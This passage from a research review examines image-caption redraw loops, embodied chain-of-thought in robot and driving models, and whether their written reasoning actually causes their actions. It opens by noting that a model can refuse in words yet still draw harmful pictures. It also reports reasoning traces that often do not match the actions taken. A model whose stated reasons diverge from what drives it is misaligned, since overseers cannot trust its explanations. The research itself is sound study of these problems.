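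The refusal rates varied a lot between training runs, and an unfamiliar code word might get past a text-only model too. But the experiment shows that a model can refuse a request in words and still be able to draw the picture. Filtering training data by caption has a similar weakness, because it misses any harmful picture whose caption doesn't mention the harmful content. Developers therefore have to test the pictures a model makes as well as its written replies.

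### Describing and redrawing in a loop

Repeatedly translating between pictures and words can also show what is lost when a picture is put into words. In a caption-and-redraw loop, a model describes a picture, draws a new one from the description alone, describes the new picture, and so on. Any detail a description omits is lost unless the generator happens to add it back.

In *The Telephone Game*, Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran such loops on seven systems with 400 pairs of pictures and captions. They scored how similar later captions were to the original, with 1 meaning the same. BAGEL started at about 0.65 to 0.70 and was still near 0.65 at the end, while VILA-U, another unified model, fell below 0.40. Some systems that did well in the first round drifted badly in later rounds.

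The losses included positions, colours, counts and style. A brown bus turned yellow, four clocks became many, and a realistic picture became a cartoon. Some pictures also gained new details, such as a city around an empty road. Performance dropped most sharply on positions and on matching attributes to the right objects.

*Saying the Unsaid* (2025) attributes the drift to associations between concepts. Both when describing a scene and when drawing it, the model tends to replace what is there with something it associates more strongly with the rest of the scene, so a cow may become a pig.

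Over many rounds, these substitutions can make very different pictures look alike. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran 700 loops of 100 rounds each, in which SDXL drew pictures and the VLM LLaVA described them. One loop began with a prime minister studying papers about a peace deal, passed through a library and ended in a luxurious red room. The final pictures fell into 12 groups, including lighthouses in storms, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. The number depends on the grouping method, which found 15 to 20 groups when applied to each setting separately, but the shared themes are easy to see.

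The describing model affected the drift much more than the generator did. Hintze and colleagues combined four of each and found that the choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per round, compared with 0.2% for the generator. Most of the variation was due to neither choice. The drawings may still have been inaccurate, since a generator can make equally large mistakes whichever model describes its drawings. In the study by Mollah and colleagues, human raters judged most unified models to be better at describing than at drawing in a single round.

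More detailed descriptions preserve more of the original picture. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro to describe photographs in enough detail for someone to recreate them, and Imagen 4.0 to redraw them from those descriptions. The new pictures were consistently more similar to their originals than to unrelated photographs. This is an easy test to pass, because a picture of a different dog would still be more similar to a photograph of a dog than to one of a truck.

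A particular face or texture is harder to preserve because a description that fits one usually fits many others, as with the artificial faces that GPT-4o had to match. Editing avoids part of this difficulty by keeping the original picture available, although *Uni-cot* (2025), which reasons in both text and images before it edits, still lists fine visual consistency as an open problem. Engineers who use captions to compress pictures also store a little extra information about the image, and a generator redraws the picture from both, as Xie and Alanwar describe. At 0.003 bits per pixel, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 400 bytes.

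## Does reasoning in text improve robot control?

Unlike an image generator, which can finish its plan before it starts to draw, a robot has to keep choosing its next movement. Any text it writes first delays that choice, so the text has to improve its movements enough to make up for the delay.

Just telling a VLA to think step by step helps it much less than it helps a large language model. Most VLAs are built on fairly small language models, and their robot training pairs pictures and instructions only with movements. Developers therefore have to teach the models what to write.

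### Training a robot to write first

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took Bridge V2, a collection of 60,000 demonstrations of people steering a robot arm remotely, and used other models to write text for every step. A vision-language model described the scene, and an object detector drew a box around each object. The researchers converted the arm's recorded positions over the next four steps into one of 729 short movement phrases, such as "move left". Google's Gemini 1.0 then wrote a plan and named the current subtask. Labelling the 2.5 million steps took a week.

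Zawalski and colleagues then trained OpenVLA to produce this text followed by the action tokens. For the arm with two cups, the text would restate the task, list the steps (reach for the red cup, grasp it, lift it), name the current step, describe the next movement, and give the pixel positions of the gripper and both cups. The model can use all of this when it predicts the action tokens.

They tested the result on a real arm, with 314 trials per model. For three models trained on the same demonstrations, the table shows success rates with the camera in its usual place and with it moved.

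| Text before each movement | Usual camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 30% |
| Plan and subtasks only | 48% | 48% |
| All fields | 66% | 64% |

RT-2-X, a VLA about seven times as large that had trained on more robot data, scored 47% and 48%.

Some of the largest gains came on tasks that required working out which object the instruction referred to. Success at "put the edible object in the bowl" rose from 25% to 88% with the usual camera and from 13% to 100% with the new one. When the task was to put a mushroom in a tall cup, writing lowered success from 80% to 30% with the usual camera but raised it from 20% to 30% with the new one. Each figure comes from only about ten trials, so the overall rates are much more reliable.

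### Three explanations of the benefit

These results don't show why the text helped. The better model wrote text, but it had also been trained on object boxes, gripper positions and plans, which the direct model had not. The text may guide the arm at run time, since a model that has just written the red cup's position can use it to aim. Learning to write the text may instead improve the model's internal representations, so that it keeps track of the cups even when it writes nothing. Or the extra tokens may help by giving the model more computation, regardless of their content.

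Testing a model that trains on the reasoning text but never writes it during the test can distinguish the second explanation from the other two. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes such a model, ERVLA. During training, ERVLA writes the reasoning text for some examples and skips it for others, a technique called reasoning dropout. During the test, it writes no reasoning, and a separate action module turns the VLM's internal states into movements.

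On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies the camera, lighting, layout and wording, ERVLA succeeded 86.9% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a version never trained on the text. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, the rates were 53.2% and 40.9%. Neither version wrote anything during the tests, so the gap must come from training. But training on the text wasn't enough by itself. Without another part of the training, in which the VLM also proposes candidate movements, success on LIBERO-Plus fell to 61.9%.

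In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), Chen, Belkhale and colleagues had earlier tested all three explanations on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. They used a VLA with 1 billion parameters and varied how they used the text in training. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with training on movements alone. None of these versions wrote text during the test.

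| Training | Change in success |
|---|---|
| First learn to write the text, then learn to move | +5.4 |
| Learn both at once, as separate tasks | +1.9 |
| Read the text in some examples, without learning to write it | +2.9 |
| Add empty tokens instead of text | −3.8 |

Reasoning dropout worked better than any of these. The model trained with it succeeded on 89.4% of trials without writing out its reasoning, compared with 90.8% for a model that always wrote its reasoning first. On these tasks, the model therefore kept nearly all the benefit of the text after it stopped writing it.

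The order of training also mattered. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that learns both tasks at once may use mostly separate parameters for them, so its movements gain little from what it learns about objects. *World Tokens* (2026) reports a similar result for a policy that learns to predict video during training but stops predicting it when deployed. Prediction improved control only when it shaped the internal states that the action module used.

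The loss with empty tokens is limited evidence against the third explanation. It rules out a benefit from length alone, at least in this small model, but it does not rule out a benefit from using text as working memory, which empty tokens can't provide.

On real robots, unlike in the earlier results, writing text at run time improved control. On tasks like those in the 2024 study, the models that had trained on text but didn't write it beat ordinary VLAs by 10% to 19%, but the model that wrote text before acting was still the best. Chen and colleagues also ran the model trained with dropout with the text on and off, and it did better with the text on. With the text off, the arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. This comparison is the strongest evidence for guidance at run time, because the training was identical in both conditions.

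Chen and colleagues think the simulated tasks vary so little that a model can memorise the information the text would have provided. Correcting the text may also make little difference in simulation. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (*When Reasoning Helps Action*, 2026) steered DeepThinkVLA towards more accurate statements about what it was grasping, but its success rate hardly changed.

### Which object to pick up, and how to move

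High-level text specifies which objects to use and in what order, while other text describes the movement itself, such as its direction or path. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* trained a model to write text and then action tokens, with different fields of text learned separately. The table shows how much each field changed the model's success rate on VLABench, in percentage points.

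The first column uses labels from the simulator, which are close to exact. In the other two columns, the model had also trained on real demonstrations labeled by object detectors and other software, in one case with reasoning dropout and in the other without it. The success rate without any text was 19.0% in the first column and 25.2% in the other two.

| Text | Simulator labels only | Automatic labels added | Automatic labels, with dropout |
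|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Next movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Path, as a list of points | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| All eight fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Text about the movement helped, but a goal or plan alone didn't. This fits the 2024 result with the usual camera, where a plan and subtasks added only 4 points. High-level text was more useful when combined with other text. For example, the movement phrase alone gave a gain of 4.1 points, and adding the current subtask and a path raised it to 7.4.

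Ling, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Think, Act*, found almost the reverse ranking. Their model, GTA-VLA, writes the steps of the task, then the image positions of the objects and contact points, then a rough path for the gripper. It succeeded on 81.2% of trials in SimplerEnv, a simulated copy of a real robot setup. The success rate fell by 3.1 points without the path, 12.4 without the task steps, and 14.5 without the object positions.

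The two rankings conflict less than they seem to. GTA-VLA has a separate action module that also receives images from a camera on the arm's wrist, so it can work out much of the movement without a written path. Removing one field from a full set is also a different test from adding one field to none. Finally, the average covers only four tasks, and the effect varied widely among them. Without the task steps, success at moving an eggplant fell from 75.0% to 33.3%, while two of the other three tasks got no worse.

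The evidence from real robots is mostly about choosing the object. In uncluttered scenes where the instruction named the object, ERVLA succeeded 96% of the time and π0.5, the successor to π0, 97%. When the instruction was indirect, such as "put away the object that is not a fruit", ERVLA succeeded 42% of the time and π0.5 31%. That lead could be chance, since there were five such instructions with five trials of each, but it is consistent with the gain on "edible object" and with the wrong choices Chen and colleagues saw when they switched the text off.

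The evidence that reasoning in text affects fine movement is weaker. The gains from movement text on VLABench were measured in simulation, and they concern direction and path, not grip force or when to let go. The movement phrases are also coarse. "Move left" can describe an arm's next four steps, but it doesn't give the distance or speed.

A better plan may also not help with the hardest part of a task. *VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored planning and movement separately on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks related to LIBERO-90. Movement was harder to learn than planning, whichever kind of plan the model used.

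### Plans in pictures and internal states

*VLA-OS* also compares kinds of plan, using the same underlying model and training data. One version planned in ordinary text. Another used special tokens for places in the image, marking objects, contact points and the gripper's path. A third generated a picture of the scene a short time ahead. The image-based versions generally succeeded more often and ran faster than the text version. The text plans also contained object boxes and gripper positions, so how a model writes a location seems to matter, as well as whether it writes one.

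Latent reasoning uses a model's internal states instead of written text. In *Latent Reasoning VLA*, Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) first trained LaRA-VLA to write its reasoning, then gradually replaced the words with these states. The model also learned to predict the visual features of the next camera image. The table shows its success on four SimplerEnv tasks.

| Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|
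| None | 55.2% |
| Written text | 58.3% |
| Latent states in place of text | 64.6% |
| Latent prediction of the next image | 63.5% |
| Both latent forms | 68.8% |

Each rate comes from 96 trials, 24 per task. Written text succeeded in three more trials than no reasoning, which is no evidence of a benefit, and latent states succeeded in six more than written text. Even the 13-trial difference between no reasoning and both latent forms is only just large enough to take seriously.

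*HALO* (Shou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has much more data from simulation. Its model writes text, generates a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the current subtask, and then moves. It attempted each of 50 tasks 100 times in scenes like those it had trained on, and again in scenes with unfamiliar surroundings.

| Reasoning | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 21.2% |
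| Text only | 76.1% | 22.5% |
| Picture only | 77.8% | 18.3% |
| Text and picture | 80.5% | 26.4% |

Text alone raised the success rate by about one percentage point, and a picture alone lowered it in unfamiliar scenes, but together they raised it by about 5 points in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes. With text and a picture together, success at ordering blocks by size rose from 37% to 58% in familiar scenes. The combination made no useful difference to shaking a bottle, which the model could already do almost every time. Shou and colleagues also found that HALO beat π0 and π0.5 on real robots, but that comparison can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

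*ThinkingVLA* (2026) supports combining the two forms, and reports gains over reasoning in words or pictures alone both in simulation and on real robots.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, give a reason to expect text to work badly for robot control. A step such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many groups of movements, so it gives the robot little guidance on which group it needs now. Their model instead produces a few latent "thoughts" for each stretch of movement. On LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test of robustness, its average success rate was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. When objects had moved from their usual places, the rates were 39.3% and 26.8%. On two real robots, it improved on π0.5's subtask completion by 26.3% and 40.4%. But the main comparison was with π0.5, not with the same model reasoning in text, so it doesn't directly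 test the argument about text.

Results on shared benchmarks don't show which form is best either. This table combines figures from Bai and colleagues with Ling and colleagues' figures for X-VLA and GTA-VLA. All the figures come from simulation.

| | Before moving | LIBERO | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Nothing | 97.1% | 41.8% |
| π0 | Nothing | 94.2% | 53.1% |
| X-VLA | Nothing | 98.1% | 76.0% |
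| ThinkAct | Text | 84.4% | 43.8% |
| GTA-VLA | Text with image positions | 98.6% | 81.2% |
| UD-VLA | Predicted image | 92.7% | 62.5% |
| LaRA-VLA | Latent states | 97.9% | 68.8% |

On LIBERO, the best models with text reasoning, latent reasoning and no reasoning score within a point of each other. On SimplerEnv, one of the two highest-scoring models reasons in text and the other does not. These differences reflect the models' design and training more than their form of reasoning. Scores for the same model also vary between papers, with π0 at 53.1% on SimplerEnv in one and 47.9% in the other.

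### The cost in delay

OpenVLA generates 7 tokens for each movement, but about 350 with embodied chain of thought. Chen and colleagues found that a model that reasoned in text before acting could make 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second, while a model with the same design and type of graphics card made 3 to 4 when it acted directly. With a faster card and optimised software, the reasoning model reached 1 to 1.2. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) points out that the delay recurs at every step and adds up over a long task.

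Bai and colleagues timed four reasoning models on the same type of graphics card. ThinkAct took 7.5 seconds per decision and the 2024 model took 4.4 seconds. Fast-ThinkAct, which replaces much of the text with latent states, took 0.8 seconds, and LaRA-VLA took 0.135 seconds. The two slowest models each have 7 billion parameters, while the other two have 3 and 4 billion, so generating text doesn't account for the whole difference in speed.

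Image-based reasoning isn't necessarily faster. *ThinkingVLA* still causes a delay when it generates its full chain of words and pictures, although it can skip parts of the chain. In *VisualThink-VLA*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) passed the model a compact set of visual evidence without generating text, which cut the delay from several seconds to less than one.

A robot can also write less often. Zawalski and colleagues kept the plan and other high-level text fixed for five steps at a time, which made the model 24% faster. It succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 63% when it rewrote everything at each step, but with 25 trials that is a difference of only about two successes. They also ran two copies of the model in parallel, one updating the high-level text while the other moved the arm. This was 40% faster than rewriting everything and succeeded 65% of the time, but it needed twice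 the computing power.

GTA-VLA divides the work similarly. Its VLM reasons slowly while a small action module keeps moving the arm, using the latest reasoning and fresh camera images. *RoboThink* (2026) separates the two further, with an outside agent whose feedback goes only to the action module.

Simulators normally pause while a model computes, so simulated success rates don't reflect most of the harm delay could do. Delay may also matter little on a real table where nothing moves until the arm touches it. It should matter more when a cup is slipping from the gripper, because a correction four seconds later is useless.

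### When writing lowers success

Inaccurate labels caused the clearest losses. Training on either automatically generated object boxes or automatically generated gripper positions lowered success on VLABench by about 6 points. The detectors often placed the same object slightly differently in nearly identical frames, so the model had to learn inconsistent answers. Reasoning dropout cut the losses to about a point, which suggests that the text was interfering with training. Wrong coordinates written during the test could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

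The write-then-act model also got worse with more text data. After training on four collections of labelled demonstrations, it scored 2.2 to 3.6 points lower on the five parts of VLABench than without that training. ERVLA, which doesn't write before it moves, kept improving as its text data grew. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* attributes the write-then-act model's drop to errors in the text that carry over into the movement. But the collections came from different robots, and the comparison had no version trained on the same demonstrations without text, so other differences in the data may have contributed.

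In other cases the text itself was wrong. When asked to pick up a screwdriver, the 2024 model labelled a hammer as the screwdriver and reached for it. When Zawalski and colleagues ran a version of the model in SimplerEnv, it made more mistakes in its reasoning than it did on real images. Writing out the reasoning no longer improved success there, but it did not reduce it either.

The format of the reasoning can also matter. GTA-VLA's success rate fell from 81.2% to 65.6% when it wrote free-form text instead of separate fields. Most of that drop came from the eggplant task. The experiment had no version without reasoning, so it doesn't show that free-form text is worse than no reasoning.

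Delay is the hardest cause to isolate. In the real-robot tests of ERVLA, the 2024 method succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 53% for π0.5 and 55% for ERVLA. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* attributes this to slow writing and to errors that spread from the text to the movement, but the systems also had different underlying models and different ways of producing movements. A better test would run one model on a real robot acting directly, writing before it acts, and pausing for as long as the writing takes before it acts. Comparing the pause with acting directly would measure the harm from delay, and comparing it with writing would measure the effect of the text.

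## Do robots act on the reasons they write?

A written plan can raise a robot's success rate without explaining the robot's movements. Vision-language models often follow their own text so closely that the image no longer affects their output. A robot may instead write a sensible reason and then move because of something else.

### The causal test

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness for their driving model, which writes three pieces of text before it outputs a path. In a perfectly faithful model, each step would depend only on the one before it:

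image → description → justification → command → path

To test this, an experimenter overwrites one step and lets the model continue. Suppose step k was z and the experimenter changes it to z′. In a faithful model,

p(path | do(step k = z′), image, earlier text) = average of p(path | command), over the commands that follow from z′

Here "do" marks a value that the experimenter set by hand. The image and the earlier text appear only on the left side of the equation, so they can't affect the car's path after the edit. If the experimenter changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if the image would have kept it in its lane.

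No practical driving model could pass this test as stated, because it needs the image for details that the text leaves out, as the robot arm does. A more workable test is whether changing the text changes the manoeuvre to match.

It is easier to check whether the text and the action agree. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs: image and description, description and justification, justification and command, command and path, and justification and path. Agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A car that writes "turn right" and drives straight can't have acted on its command. But on a clear, straight road, a car might write "lane keeping" and drive straight, so that all five pairs agree, even if it didn't act on what it wrote. The image could have produced the words and the path separately, in which case the car would have driven straight whatever it wrote.

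Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model always passes the five checks, assuming that each step follows from the last in meaning as well as in cause. A car that mistook a green light for a red one and wrote "red light" would fail the first check, even if that text caused it to stop. The first check therefore detects misperception as well as unfaithful reasoning.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) describes an earlier test that makes a robot model act after only part of its reasoning trace, then measures how much that action differs from the one it takes after the full trace. A large difference suggests that the rest of the trace matters. Even with no written reasoning, the model's action was notably close to its final one. The paper suggests that this is because the model started as OpenVLA, which had learned to act without writing. The test can't separate the effect of losing what the missing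 text says from the effect of cutting the trace short.

### Better paths without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues also compared two versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, on 200 scenes. One had learned from demonstrations, and the other had also been trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed and whether each text fitted the scene, and the researchers checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

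After reinforcement learning, the path's sideways position improved most reliably in scenes where the text had improved too. But it also improved in scenes where the texts from before and after training were equally wrong, and in some where the earlier text was better. When the two texts were of similar quality, progress along the road improved about as often whether or not they fitted the scene.

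Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which is fair. If the model produces a better path after writing the same words, it may have learned to carry out "slow down for the cyclist" more accurately, so the improvement doesn't show that it ignores the words.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, make the stronger claim that a driving model's written reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause its plan. They trained driving models on about 50,000 examples and removed different kinds of information. Removing the chain of thought hardly affected the planned paths, but removing the car's speed, past positions and route made them much worse. One model with neither images nor reasoning planned at least as well as the full model.

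But this experiment compares models with different training. A model that never learned to write may find another way to plan, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model that does write uses its text.

Another reason for doubt is that the driving models learned from explanations written to fit a known action. GPT-4.1 had the human driver's future path in its prompt when it wrote the explanations for Song and colleagues. Gemini had pictures of the path and a chart of the car's speed when it wrote those for Foutter and colleagues. Training on such explanations could teach a model to give a plausible account of a manoeuvre without teaching it to use that account when it drives.

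### Editing what a driving model writes

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They kept the images fixed, edited the reasoning of four driving models and measured how far the planned path moved. Because any rewording can shift the path slightly, they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase.

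The table shows the remaining shift as a percentage of the shift when the researchers blanked out the cameras. ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.

| | Text deleted | Filler | Another scene's decision | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
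| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to the deletion of their text than to a change in its meaning. They seem to need something in the place where reasoning normally goes, but its meaning matters less. Alpamayo-1.5 reacted to all three changes of meaning and hardly at all to deletion. It has the same design as Alpamayo-R1 but was also trained with reinforcement learning, which may have made its driving depend more on what it writes. If so, reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a model to bypass its reasoning.

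Manalu and colleagues describe even Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning as weakly coupled to its driving. The percentages may make the link look weaker than it is, because blanking the cameras is such a drastic change. When they changed the written decision, the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path moved about 2.1 metres more than it did after a paraphrase. Passing a stopped truck on the other side might not require a much larger shift. But the score measures how far the path moved, not whether it moved in the direction the new text called for.

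Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited text matched their driving. When AutoVLA wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155, which is about chance, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. AutoVLA's text matched its path most often, but it was not the model that reacted most to a change in meaning. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both what it writes and where it goes.

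The Alpamayo models' low scores are weaker evidence against them than they seem. On a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still finish to the right of where it was heading. For this reason, Foutter and colleagues told Gemini not to infer a manoeuvre from sideways distance alone. Manalu and colleagues' printed examples for Alpamayo-1.5 are small nudges, so the end of the path doesn't reliably show whether the car did what the model wrote.

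In another test, Manalu and colleagues erased an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. They did this for 425 objects across three models. The new text never treated the missing object as still there, so the reasoning did respond to the image. But the path didn't always change to match the text. For example, Alpamayo-1.5 switched from nudging right to nudging left in its text, while its path stayed about the same. They don't report how often this happened.

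*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.1) across 13 models between how well they answered questions about causes in a scene and how accurately they planned a path. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. A low correlation across models also wouldn't show that any one model's text has no effect on its path. The researchers also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene, and its path didn't change, but the larger set of edits by Manalu and colleagues is better evidence about that model.

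### Giving a robot arm the right or wrong trace

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest causal experiment on a robot arm. It tests DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new trace before every ten movements, on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks. All ten tasks use the same scene with the same objects on the table, so the image doesn't show whether the robot should turn on the stove or move the bowl.

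The researchers made a text wrong by replacing each object's name with that of another object. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They edited the instruction, the trace or neither, and ran each condition for 600 episodes.

| Instruction | Trace | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Wrong | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
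| Wrong | Correct | 59.3% |

For the last condition, they had the model write a trace from the correct instruction and the current image, then inserted it beside the wrong instruction. Success was 47.8 points higher than when the model reasoned from the wrong instruction, and it rose on all ten tasks, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. The original goal was stated only in the inserted trace, so the trace's content must have affected the robot's movements.

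But success remained 38.0 points below the rate with both texts correct. Before running this condition, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points. When the instruction was correct, renaming the objects in the trace lowered success by only 20.8 points. The arm apparently used both the instruction and the trace. If the trace alone had determined the action, a correct trace would have restored almost all the success, and a wrong one would have removed most of it.

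The results show more clearly that correct traces helped than how much they helped. Each correct trace replaced a wrong one, and no condition left the trace empty, so some of the gain may have come from removing misleading text. The method of inserting traces also duplicated the markers around them, which could have changed the success rates a little.

The drop in performance after a wrong trace doesn't show whether the arm followed the new words or the wrong trace merely disrupted its movements. Most of the substitute names referred to objects that weren't in the scene. Trinh and colleagues watched five episodes of one task with renamed objects, and in the two that failed, the arm moved toward the object named in the altered trace. A better test would change the names so that the trace describes another task that is possible in the scene, and count how often the arm completes that task.

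Some models follow the trace more closely. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GraspVLA was given a trace for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task in the trace 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

These results are consistent with Karnik and colleagues' finding that making DeepThinkVLA's statements more accurate hardly changed its success rate. Naming the wrong object throughout a trace is a much larger change than correcting small errors, so a trace can steer the arm even if its usual mistakes do little harm.

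### Correcting a robot's trace

If a trace affects the robot's movement, a person may be able to correct the robot by correcting the trace. Zawalski and colleagues tried this by having a person give feedback in ordinary language and having their robot model act on a trace revised to reflect it. According to Trinh and colleagues, one correction per attempt raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

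This is a large practical benefit, and it is hard to explain if the text had no effect on the model's actions. But the corrected trace contained information the model didn't have, such as which object was the screwdriver. The result therefore shows that a person can steer the robot by correcting its trace, but not that the original trace fully explained why the robot was about to move.

Another model can also make the corrections. In *From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol corrected mistakes in the movements that a robot model had written. Without further training, the robot model's success rate increased from 24% to 52% at inserting a flower and from 22% to 40% at a task with a chemistry tube.

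### When the scene already identifies the task

A robot is unlikely to learn from words that add no new information. Xie and Alanwar tested this with instructions instead of reasoning traces. They ran OpenVLA-OFT, which moves without writing first, in two kinds of simulated scenes.

In LIBERO-Goal, only the instruction identifies the task. In LIBERO-Object, each target has its own arrangement of other objects, so the robot can work out the task from the layout. The researchers kept the scene the same but replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible in that scene. For example, the layout might indicate one grocery item while the instruction asked for a different one that was also in view.

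In LIBERO-Goal, the robot completed the task in the new instruction 97% of the time. In LIBERO-Object, it did so 0% to 1% of the time and almost always completed the usual task for that layout. When LIBERO-Object's instructions were gibberish, the robot still completed the usual task 97% to 100% of the time. With gibberish instructions in LIBERO-Goal, it mostly repeated one behavior, such as turning on the stove.

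The difference also appeared in a single policy trained on both kinds of scene and two other sets of tasks. It followed the new instruction 98% of the time in LIBERO-Goal and 0% in LIBERO-Object, so the difference did not depend on training a separate policy for each kind of scene.

Another policy, π0.5, was less extreme. It also followed the new instruction 97% of the time in LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-Object, it completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the layout's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. It still used the instruction, but it handled the instruction's conflict with the layout badly. How much a robot relies on redundant words therefore depends on its training as well as on the scene.

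Xie and Alanwar then tried to create this redundancy. They painted a coloured square on every LIBERO-Goal training image, with a different colour for each task, so that the image alone identified the task. The redundancy did not make this policy ignore language. When the square and the instruction conflicted, the policy followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares.

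The base model could already use instructions, so it apparently didn't need to learn what the squares meant. A robot seems to rely on whichever useful cue it learns first. So the pattern across the scenes is real, but redundancy can't fully explain it.

Wrong written traces also did the most harm where the robot needed words to know what to do. In an earlier run, Trinh and colleagues found that renaming the objects in DeepThinkVLA's trace lowered success by 19.3 points in LIBERO-Goal, but by only 3.2 points in LIBERO-Object and by 4.7 and 6.2 points in two other sets of tasks.

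This may also explain why editing the text often has little effect on driving models. A car's speed, recent path and surroundings usually show what it will do over the next few seconds, so a sentence such as "keep to the lane" adds little information. The text and the path will nearly always agree on an ordinary road, so agreement there is the weakest evidence that the text caused the path.

### Training text and action to agree

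Foutter and colleagues tried to make reasoning more faithful by rewarding consistency. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 40,000 driving traces, marking whether each of the five pairs agreed. On a sample of 100 traces, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to make the same judgements. It reached a balanced accuracy of 87%, compared with 50% for guessing.

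Pinocchio served as a critic during reinforcement learning. The driving model received a higher reward for a path close to the human driver's and for text that Pinocchio judged consistent. The model was trained on American roads, and the table shows its results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training | Average path error | All five pairs agree | Justification and path agree |
|---|---|---|---|
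| Demonstrations only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for the path | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reward for the path and consistency | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Adding the critic raised full agreement by 18 points compared with rewarding the path alone, but increased the path error by about 4%. The model rewarded for matching expert reasoning described the scene accurately more often than the model trained with the critic, 76.9% of the time compared with 69.2%.

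Gemini both provided the critic's labels and judged these results, so the test favours a model trained to match Gemini's judgements. A more basic problem is that the driving model can earn the consistency reward either by learning to act on its text or by learning to describe more accurately a path it would have taken anyway. Either would make the text more useful to a reader, but only the first would make it causally faithful.

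They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model changed both its reasoning and its path appropriately in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as 1.6 times the response, but the counts are small. All the models failed to respond properly to most of the hazards, so the test is little evidence that consistency training makes driving safer in rare situations.

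*From Reasoning to Action* avoids part of this ambiguity by changing the action but not the text. The robot model writes a movement and the point in the image where the gripper should end up, then turns random noise into an action. Zhang and colleagues froze the parts that produce the text and the action, and trained only a small component that chooses the starting noise. They rewarded this component when the action matched the written movement and when the predicted next image showed the gripper in the right place.

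The average gap between the written and actual change of position fell from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres. Agreement on whether to open or close the gripper rose from 69.8% to 91.8%. The success rate rose less, from 47.5% to 51.8% on VLABench and from 73.5% to 75.5% on RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark. Each score comes from about 500 trials, so either gain could be due to chance. The arm was already within half a centimetre of the written position, so the gripper was probably the more important mismatch.

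This training may also make corrections more useful, because a robot that does what its text specifies benefits more when someone improves the text. When GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the trained model, success rose from 26% to 66% on the flower task and from 30% to 52% on the tube task. Both final rates were higher than the corrected model achieved without the training.

### Checking the outcome before moving

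A robot can also write a correct plan and fail to carry it out. In one set of tests on familiar tasks in *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model's plans were always correct, so most failures came from the movements. For example, it might write "pick up the soup" but grasp the cream cheese.

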